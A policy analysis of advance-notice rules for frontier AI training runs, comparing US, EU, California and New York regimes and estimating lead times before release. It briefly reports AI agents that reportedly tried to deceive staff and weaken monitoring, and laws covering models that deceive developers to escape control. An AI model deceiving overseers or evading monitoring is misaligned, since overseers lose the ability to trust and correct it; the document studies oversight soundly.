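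Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

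### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed that threshold. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Three of the entries are video generators, which are unlikely to help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative.

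The totals should rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) centrally projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Projections based on public models also leave out the models officials most need notice of, which are those that companies keep entirely to themselves.

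A testing body could probably read 200 short notices over several years, but it could not examine 200 models closely. One way to keep the number down is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Epoch AI counts the models that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Historically there were about three in a typical year, and the central projection for 2030 is eleven. If leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of that is 10^26, so the US threshold happens to be about right for late 2026.

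A moving threshold would stop covering older levels of ability as they became cheap to reach, but that is acceptable if the purpose of a notice is to learn about new ones. It would be less suitable for a rule meant to limit the spread of a known danger. Companies would also need to know the current threshold, and the size of the largest run is often secret. The government could solve this by publishing an updated threshold once a year.

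### The alternatives to compute

Measured capability fits the risk better than anything else on the list. A government worried about hacking can ask whether a model is good at hacking, however the developer made it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own policies to decide when to strengthen security and restrict deployment. The US early access system also uses a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. But measured capability can't trigger a notice before a run starts. Testing unfinished versions during training gives some warning, but later training may add skills those versions lacked. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, since a weak test may miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

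Company size is easier to establish because accountants already measure it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a draft bill in the US House of Representatives that would cover companies that have trained, or begun training, a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A second category starts at $500 million. These thresholds are partly the result of bargaining. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers in the state's AI safety bill, SB 53, from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The bill, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

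Spending on a single training run reflects the run's size more directly than a company's revenue does. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost threshold of $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. They cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would bring the figure to about 2.9 × 10^26 by 2026. With a threshold in dollars, legislators would not have to update the number as chips got cheaper, but companies could argue about which costs belong to the run.

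A trigger based on computing clusters gives the earliest physical sign of a large run. The 2023 US order set its threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 320,000 A100s. The 100,000 A100s in the earlier example fall well below that, yet at 40% utilisation they could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 93 days. The threshold therefore has to be fairly low to catch every large run. Two proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate clusters from 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second, and another starts at just sixteen Nvidia H100s, a newer chip. At those levels, officials would be notified of many clusters that only serve customers. A developer could also split a run between sites to stay under the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning is well suited to this because the machines need to exchange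 updates less often.

The newest proposed trigger is the use of AI to develop AI. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations that include transparency about automated AI research and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a revised bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk for it. The argument for this trigger is that a company could make rapid progress through internal use, well before it releases anything. If AI shortens the time between models, officials also get less warning of the next one.

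A trigger based on how much AI contributes to a company's research has no good unit of measurement yet. A regulator could ask what share of research tasks AI completes without help, or how much faster the company's research has become, but both answers would come from the company's own records. Requiring notice for any use of AI in research would cover every developer whose engineers use a coding assistant, while waiting until research involves no human input would bring the notice too late. For now, AI's contribution to research seems more useful as a regular question for companies that already report than as a way to identify new ones.

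### Using the triggers in sequence

Heim and Koessler recommend applying a compute threshold first and capability thresholds afterwards. With a 10^25 threshold, the developer of the 7.2 × 10^25 model would report the planned run before it began, then test the model during training and again after reinforcement learning. If the model proved good at finding serious software flaws, the developer would tighten security and officials could begin the protective work they had planned. If not, the developer could drop any precautions it had taken only because of the model's size. With a 10^26 threshold, officials would not hear about the run in advance unless the developer expected later training to push the total over the threshold.

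The sequence still misses capable models that use little compute. Regulators could catch some of them by requiring developers that already report large runs to report any model that passes a capability threshold, whatever its size. This would cover their distilled models, and the extra cost should be modest because the largest developers test for such capabilities anyway. It would not cover a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and never tests the result.

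Company size can be a further condition. Anthropic (2026) proposes safety duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Sacks objected in November 2026 that a proposed 10^25 line was about 100 times too low for leading models and could burden smaller developers. A size condition like Anthropic's would address much of that objection by exempting most small companies.

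The $1 billion threshold could also exempt a company that trains a leading model. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, even a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $700 million in rented chips, so a new company with little revenue could in principle do this and stay under $1 billion. Such a threshold makes sense for expensive duties like outside audits, but a notice costs the developer very little, so there is a good case for requiring one based on compute alone.

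## Writing the notice: what developers report and when

After choosing who must report, a government must decide what developers send, when they send it and which office receives it. The European Union requires developers to notify officials if a model will cross a compute threshold. The United States drafted a similar requirement and then abandoned it. California's SB 53 instead requires reports on risks and incidents, as will New York's RAISE Act from January 2027.

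| | US proposed rule of 2024 (never in force) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 per second, current or planned within six months | A model that has reached 10^25 FLOP or will reach it | Models above 10^26 FLOP; some duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
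| **Content** | Training plans, security, control of the weights, test results | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Safety plans; incident reports |
| **Timing** | Every quarter, with detailed answers 30 days after questions | Within two weeks | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours |
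| **Recipient** | Bureau of Industry and Security | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Confidentiality** | No disclosure unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defence | Officials must protect trade secrets | Reports exempt from public records law | Developers may redact sensitive parts of what they publish |
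| **Maximum penalty** | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Under the two state laws, a company that trains a large enough model becomes subject to the rules, but it does not have to file anything just because it starts a run. The penalties also differ. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of €300 million. The American fine would have been trivial next to the cost of a frontier run, although the possibility of prison might have worried executives more.

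### The American attempt, 2023 to 2025

President Biden created the first reporting duty in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations.

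A company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, the company had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

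Biden also required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report its location and capacity. The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models, including customers who came through a foreign reseller. Officials might therefore have learned of a training run from reports about the data centre, even if the developer had not reported it.

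The job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls and surveys defence suppliers. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes the survey as a pilot.

BIS then proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Companies would email a notification on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each email would only have to identify the reportable activities planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. If BIS took a week to send its questions, officials could learn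 of a planned run in mid-April and get the details in late May. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

BIS raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey. "Training" now explicitly included later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the draft did not settle whether pretraining and later training counted as one run or two.

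BIS justified the reporting requirements by the needs of military suppliers. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Officials argued that they had to know whether capable models would be available to defence companies, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly.

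### The argument over the proposed rule

Industry groups mostly objected to how often developers would have to report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, would have accepted reports once or twice a year and asked for 60 days to answer questions. BIS had estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. CCIA divided this by 15, the most companies BIS thought the rule might cover, and called the result of 333 hours per company a vast underestimate.

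Even if CCIA was right, the cost looks bearable. If reporting took ten times as many hours as estimated, at $200 an hour, a company would spend about $670,000 a year on it. That is around 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a single run at the threshold.

Less frequent reports would also have left gaps. With quarterly reports that each look six months ahead, every starting date is covered by two consecutive reports, so a company that had not settled its plans by the first would have to report them in the second. With two reports a year, each starting date would be covered only once. With annual reports, officials might not hear of a run that started in the second half of the year until after it had begun. CCIA suggested that a company with no new developments should confirm its earlier report, which would have saved more work with less downside for the government. BIS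 had already planned something similar.

Other commenters thought quarterly reports were too slow. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from a Washington think tank, recommended letting BIS request extra reports after a sudden breakthrough. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for companies to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. It also asked for the raw data from red-team tests, because averages can hide a one-in-a-thousand result that matters for a risk such as a biological attack. Finally, it requested anonymous profiles of the testers, so that officials could judge whether a clean result came from subject experts.

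Chaudhry and IAPS both wanted employees to be able to report directly to the government. A company's report can meet every requirement and still omit a finding on which its own researchers disagree. Chaudhry also wanted a registry of large collections of chips, which officials could compare with what developers told them.

Concern about secrecy was broader. BIS described the information as extremely sensitive, yet companies would have sent their notifications to an ordinary email address. CCIA asked for a safer method and an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. The software industry association SIIA (2024) also wanted clearer safeguards, and rules compatible with those in other countries. These requests were reasonable, and the government could have met them without collecting any less information.

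### What the government actually collected

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final, so no quarterly notifications fell due under it. That leaves the January 2024 survey, through which BIS said in September 2024 that it had collected information. BIS made arrangements for companies that had "already submitted complete information", but did not say how many companies there were or summarise their answers.

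Officials probably learned more from the survey about plans and security than about finished models above the threshold. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The first model that Epoch AI lists above that level, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025. Its training must have begun while Biden's order was in force, but any report xAI made about it would have been confidential.

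So the American attempt is weak evidence about whether advance notice works. It does show that the government could issue a compulsory survey within three months, and that a system based on an executive order can end in a day.

### The European duty to notify

Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition makes this an advance notice. The run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the previous section lasts 67 days and, at a steady pace, would pass 10^25 on the tenth day. A developer that counted two weeks from that day could notify the Commission as late as day 24. One that counts from its training plan must notify it within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold, and it will often learn this before the first day.

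The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 favour the earlier date. Developers should estimate the total compute before a large pretraining run begins, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance anyway. They can base the estimate on the hardware or the model's design, and should aim to be within 30% of the true figure. With that margin, if the estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, so a developer whose estimate is just below the threshold would do well to contact the AI Office early. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

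The notification can be very short. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, but Article 52 does not require an expected release date, a security plan or a forecast of capabilities. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody reported, it can designate it as having systemic risk. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should help outsiders spot some omissions.

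Developers report more detail under the Code of Practice, which they can sign voluntarily to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories that build the largest models write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and send it to the AI Office. The framework includes an estimate of when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have built so far, which is probably the most useful forecast in the European system. By the time they release a model, they normally also submit a report on its test results and safeguards. After a serious incident, they have between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. The limit is five days if a model's weights are stolen.

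The duty to notify began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now also demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so a developer that plans to use a model only internally may not have to report it.

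### Reports to California and New York

SB 53 fills part of that gap. Since January 2026, large developers have had to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. For instance, a company whose unreleased model writes code for the company's data centres would have to summarise its conclusions about whether the model could escape human control. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

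The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. They contain the developer's own conclusions, so officials may learn that it considers a risk low without seeing the test behind that judgement. Developers also don't have to report a set list of facts, such as the model's size or the number of employees using it, that would let officials compare them.

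Incident reports have a narrower trigger. Developers must report theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model if any of these causes death or injury. They must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and any model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed that agents working on internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A developer would have to report something like this to California only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

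New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes also lowered the maximum fines, which were $10 million and $30 million in the legislature's version. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. But the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation could cancel out much of the difference.

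### Reporting how much AI contributes to AI research

Politicians and companies proposed several new federal reporting duties in 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of 25 June on reporting dangerous capabilities. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reports that in September senators wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to enforce disclosure. A draft by Anthropic would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but Lau and colleagues note that it would also override some state laws, including SB 53. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, a defence official, to set up ways of reporting incidents.

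Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 requiring major developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). The proposal came while the Super Intelligence Force was working out the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

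ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint published in August, sets out the idea in detail. Developers would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. ARI modeled this schedule on the quarterly and urgent reports that American companies file for investors. The additional report would address the complaint by IAPS and Chaudhry that a quarterly system misses sudden changes.

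Companies would mainly report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each area of research. They could add estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement, because auditors cannot easily check them. They would also report how many of the AI's outputs a person examines and whether that person has the time, information and power to stop a bad one. If one employee had to review 10,000 outputs a day, for example, the company could report that a person examined every output, but it would also have to report that the reviewer had too little time.

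ARI singles out this subject for several reasons. Faster research could speed up every other danger, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. People also tend to supervise less as they automate more, so it will be harder to start collecting good records later. Researchers still disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or soon stall, and much of the evidence is inside companies with an incentive to keep it private.

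The share of compute is a sensible starting point, but it depends heavily on what counts as autonomous work. Suppose AI agents use 5% of a company's research compute to design experiments and write code, and the experiments use the other 95%. If only the compute that runs the agents counts, the company reports 5%. If every experiment that an agent starts by itself also counts, the company could report almost 100%. ARI would leave these measurement rules to the regulator, which would have to set them before different companies' figures could be compared.

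ARI would penalise developers for knowingly false statements and missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection matters when the most useful report makes the company look bad. The rules would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Like Anthropic's size condition, the spending requirement could exempt a newcomer.

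### A model notice

A better notice would combine the European trigger, which depends on the developer's plan, with the American draft's broader questions. Belfield lists most of the facts a company could share before training. The table applies them to the invented run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its last row is based on ARI's proposal.

| Field | Example entry | What the recipient can do | What a leak would expose |
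|---|---|---|---|
| **Planned compute** | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, up to 3 × 10^25 for later training | See which thresholds the model will cross | The company's budget and ambitions |
| **Dates** | Pretraining from 1 March to 7 May 2027; later training until 30 July; release in September at the earliest | Reserve testers and prepare other agencies | A release schedule that competitors could try to beat |
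| **Site** | 100,000 A100 chips; address, owner and power supply | Check the other figures and warn the owner about spies | A target for sabotage, and clues about costs |
| **Data types** | 30 trillion tokens of text, code and images; no pathogen genomes | Choose which tests to prepare | Valuable sources, or evidence for copyright lawsuits |
| **Expected capabilities** | 70% chance of passing the company's threshold for finding software flaws, 5% for biological weapons, with reasons | Decide which defenders to contact first | The product's likely strengths, and what a thief would gain |
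| **Security** | RAND Level 3; 40 employees can copy the weights | Offer help with weak points | A guide to breaking in |
| **Planned tests** | Monthly tests during training; company cyber team from 10 May; outside testers for four weeks in August | Find gaps and later check whether the tests took place | Which dangers the company may overlook |
| **AI's role in the work** | Share of compute in autonomous research; people review one output in 20 | Notice if research is speeding up or supervision is weakening | The company's research methods |

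The later training in the first row takes the total just over the American threshold, so the form has to ask about both stages.

Officials can also check several fields against one another. Belfield suggests comparing the compute, duration, amount of data and expected capability, and asking questions if they are inconsistent. In this example, the chips and dates fit the reported compute at 40% utilisation. If the company had reported 3 × 10^25 for the same chips and dates, utilisation would be only 17%. There might be an innocent explanation, such as customers using the same machines, but officials would know to ask why utilisation was so low.

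The capability forecast is the least reliable entry, and companies have reasons to distort it, since a high forecast attracts scrutiny and a low one may look careless afterwards. The entry is more useful if it includes a probability and the reasons behind it, because officials can then compare a company's forecasts with its results over several models and judge how much to trust the next one.

Belfield notes that satellite images can reveal power plants and gas turbines, and that a cluster drawing a gigawatt makes economic sense mainly for training, so the site is less secret than it looks. Security details are much more dangerous to leak. A competitor that learns the release date may bring its own launch forward, but a foreign intelligence service that learns who can copy the weights may steal the model. It would be wise to keep the security field in a separate encrypted annex that only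 the agency responsible for protecting the company can open. Testers need the dates, data types and planned tests, but not the list of employees with access to the weights.

Plans also change, so the notice needs a rule for updates. A reasonable rule would require the company to correct the notice within a week if planned compute changes by more than 30%, the finishing date moves by more than two weeks, or the model turns out to be dangerous in a way the company did not expect. Without the rule on dates, testers could reserve August for a model that is ready in June.

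## Calculating how much lead time each signal gives

Officials can use the dates in a notice to work out how long they have to prepare, provided the notice arrives in time. Other signals can reach them years before a notice or long after it. The table lists the main signals in order, with the estimated time between each one and a model's public release. It assumes a 90-day pretraining run and a release one to seven months after pretraining ends. That gap was about one month for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 and about seven months for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023.

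| Signal | What follows | Time left before public release |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a data centre begins | 1 to 3.6 years of building | 16 months to 4½ years |
| Developer gives notice of a run, one month ahead in this example | Final preparations | 5 to 11 months |
| Pretraining begins | 90 days of computation | 4 to 10 months |
| Developer tests the half-trained model | 45 more days of computation | 2½ to 8½ months |
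| Pretraining ends and a base model exists | Later training and testing | 1 to 7 months |
| Employees start using the model widely | Weeks or months of internal use | Under 1 month to 6 months |
| Selected partners get the model | Restricted use | Usually none; about 2 months in one case |
| The public gets the model | Open-weight models catch up in 4 to 7 months | None |

### Data centre construction

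Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the stages of a data centre's construction, starting from the first visible land clearing. If it sees a finished roof but no sign that the site is running, it assumes that installing and connecting the machines will take 150 days, so even an official who notices only the roof has about five months before the site starts running. Clouds and infrequent high-resolution images can make these dates inaccurate, but usually not by enough to matter when the lead time is a year or more.

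The data centers Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a figure of under two years for the largest ones. The fastest project was xAI's Colossus 2. Quartz (2026) reported that it was aiming to reach a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, in 12 months.

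Earthworks for a new data centre are the only signal that leaves enough time to build a secure facility or train specialist staff. But officials get this signal only once per data centre, because after the site opens, its owner can start one large training run after another without further earthworks.

### How quickly a run crosses a threshold

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs:

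100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The time to each threshold is then:

- **10^25 FLOP:** 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days.
- **10^26 FLOP:** 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

At 30% utilisation, the run would need 39 days to reach 10^26 operations, and at 50% it would need 23. Either way, a developer can reach the American threshold in about a month on a cluster that only just meets the size limit in the 2023 US order.

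A run of 10^27 FLOP, Sacks's rough figure for leading models in late 2026, would take the same cluster 289 days. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 320,000 such chips.

The start of training gives less and less warning that a model will cross a fixed threshold, because clusters are growing quickly. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a developer's cluster grew at that rate, the time to reach 10^26 would fall from 29 days to about 14 after seven months, and to about a week after 14 months.

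It may give more warning of the very largest models, because developers have used their extra chips to train bigger models instead of finishing sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. An Epoch researcher, commenting on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, wrote that recent large runs, such as Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. If the trend has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 take seven or eight months, so the table's 90 days is too short for them.

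Training time probably cannot keep growing for long. A developer that waits before starting can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run risks producing a worse model than a shorter one that started later. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve the return on a dollar of computing by a factor of g each year. For a model due on a fixed date, a run of L years produces a result proportional to:

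L × g^(−L)

This is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln(g). In Epoch's central estimates, algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is 4.05 and L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months and expects runs to reach the limit around May 2027. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improved ninefold a year, the same formula would give 4.8 months, and officials would get less warning from the start of even the largest runs.

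### Runs that finish before the notice

A 29-day run can fit between two quarterly reports. If the reports are 91 days apart and the run starts on a random day, there is about a two in three chance that neither report falls during it.

Under the American draft rule, notifications are due on 15 April and 15 July. If a company decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May, and the run reached 10^26 FLOP on 30 May, its next notification would be due 46 days later, on 15 July. If it then released the model as quickly as OpenAI seems to have released GPT-5.5, the model would be public on 29 June, 16 days before the company had to notify the government.

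The draft would have avoided this if the company had known its plans by 15 April, because each notification had to cover the next six months. The company probably would have known about a first pretraining run on a new cluster by then, since such runs tie up a large fraction of a company's computing power, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes. A late decision is more plausible when a company restarts a failed run with a new design, or gives later training far more compute than planned because it is working well.

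The European deadline is shorter, but developers also reach the European threshold sooner. On the 100,000-chip cluster, a developer passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day. If it counts the two weeks from then, the notice is due on day 17. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would finish on day 15, before the notice was due.

Even when the deadline is counted from the developer's plan, the notice can arrive after the model passes the threshold. If the developer settles the plan a week before training begins, the notice is due on day 7 of training, four days after the model passes the threshold. The Commission would get notice before training starts only if the developer settled its plan more than two weeks before the start or chose to notify it early. A better rule for fast clusters would make the notice due before training starts, with an exception for developers who could not have known that the run would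 cross the threshold.

### From trained model to release

Few companies publish all the dates needed to measure the later stages. The records for these four models are better than most.

| Model | Known milestone | First release outside the company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended in August 2022 | Public, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers had three weeks with it | Public, 7 August 2025 | At least 3 weeks |
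| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use began on 24 February 2026 | Partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining reportedly ended on 24 March 2026 | Paying users, 23 April 2026 | 30 days |

GPT-4 is the standard example of a long gap between internal use and release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used and tested the model internally for roughly six months before releasing it. A government with access from August 2022 could have run its tests, repeated any with doubtful results and briefed its agencies before the public had heard of the model.

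Delaney and colleagues think internal-only periods have become shorter since then. Their evidence for GPT-5 is that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to it for three weeks before release. They acknowledge that three weeks is a minimum, because OpenAI may have been testing the model for much longer.

GPT-5.5 may have had the shortest gap between the end of pretraining and release. Enterprise DNA (2026), relaying a report by The Information, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 March that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and would release it in "a few weeks". OpenAI's Greg Brockman later confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5, which reached paying subscribers on 23 April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) says outside developers could build on it a day later. The March date is second-hand. A month is also very little time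 for later training and safety tests, so OpenAI may have begun some of that work on unfinished versions. If the date is right, a government that wanted even 30 days with the model would have needed it on the day pretraining ended.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* is the most useful record of what a developer learns at each stage. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, which worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first, before letting employees use an early version widely. The important finding for defenders was that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The card presents this as a result of testing and does not date it. A government that had heard only about the early signs would have known to expect a strong model,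 but might not have anticipated its hacking ability.

The card also shows that the stages overlap. Employees were using an early version while Anthropic was still working on the final one, so the model had no single completion date. Anthropic tests several versions, called snapshots, and judges a model by the trend across them as well as by the versions it might release. Officials with access to only the last snapshot would miss the trend and most of the lead time. Government organisations were among the outside testers of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic doesn't say when they started, so we cannot tell how much of the 42 days they had.

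Anthropic then released the model only to its Project Glasswing partners. A limited release like this can prolong the warning. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the choice as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. A defender has to write and test a patch, whereas an attacker only has to write an exploit, so giving both the same AI speeds up the attacker more. In 80 to 95% of runs of the game, the developer did best by giving defenders the AI first. These percentages are not strong evidence because the estimates behind them came from language models, but the argument that patching takes extra steps is convincing.

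Anthropic later developed its Claude Fable models to make similar capabilities more widely available, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Claude Fable 5 seems to have launched around June 2026, judging by survey dates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That would have given the partners about two months of lead time.

OpenAI, a competitor, was much quicker, releasing GPT-5.5 to paying customers 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names both models as being behind some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed. The two models were not necessarily equal, and GPT-5.5 had safeguards. Still, a government that wants to know how long it has should estimate when any developer will release a similar capability, which it cannot do from one developer's schedule. If GPT-5.5 was similar enough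 to count, the lead time was at most 58 days from when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally.

### Models that stay inside the company

Long periods of internal use still occur, though the seven-month gap before GPT-4's release now looks unusual. In August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition for school students. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that this model was still months from release. A government that watched only OpenAI's releases would have underestimated how capable the company's models were at mathematics that summer.

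Companies may also have more reason to hold back models as AI does more of their research, because a model that speeds up research gives its owner an advantage, and releasing it helps competitors. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on this question. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. One interviewee thought companies would sell smaller, distilled models and never release the large one. Others cited commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's tendency to boast as reasons the models might not stay internal. Twenty people are too few to settle the question, but the possibility is serious enough to plan for.

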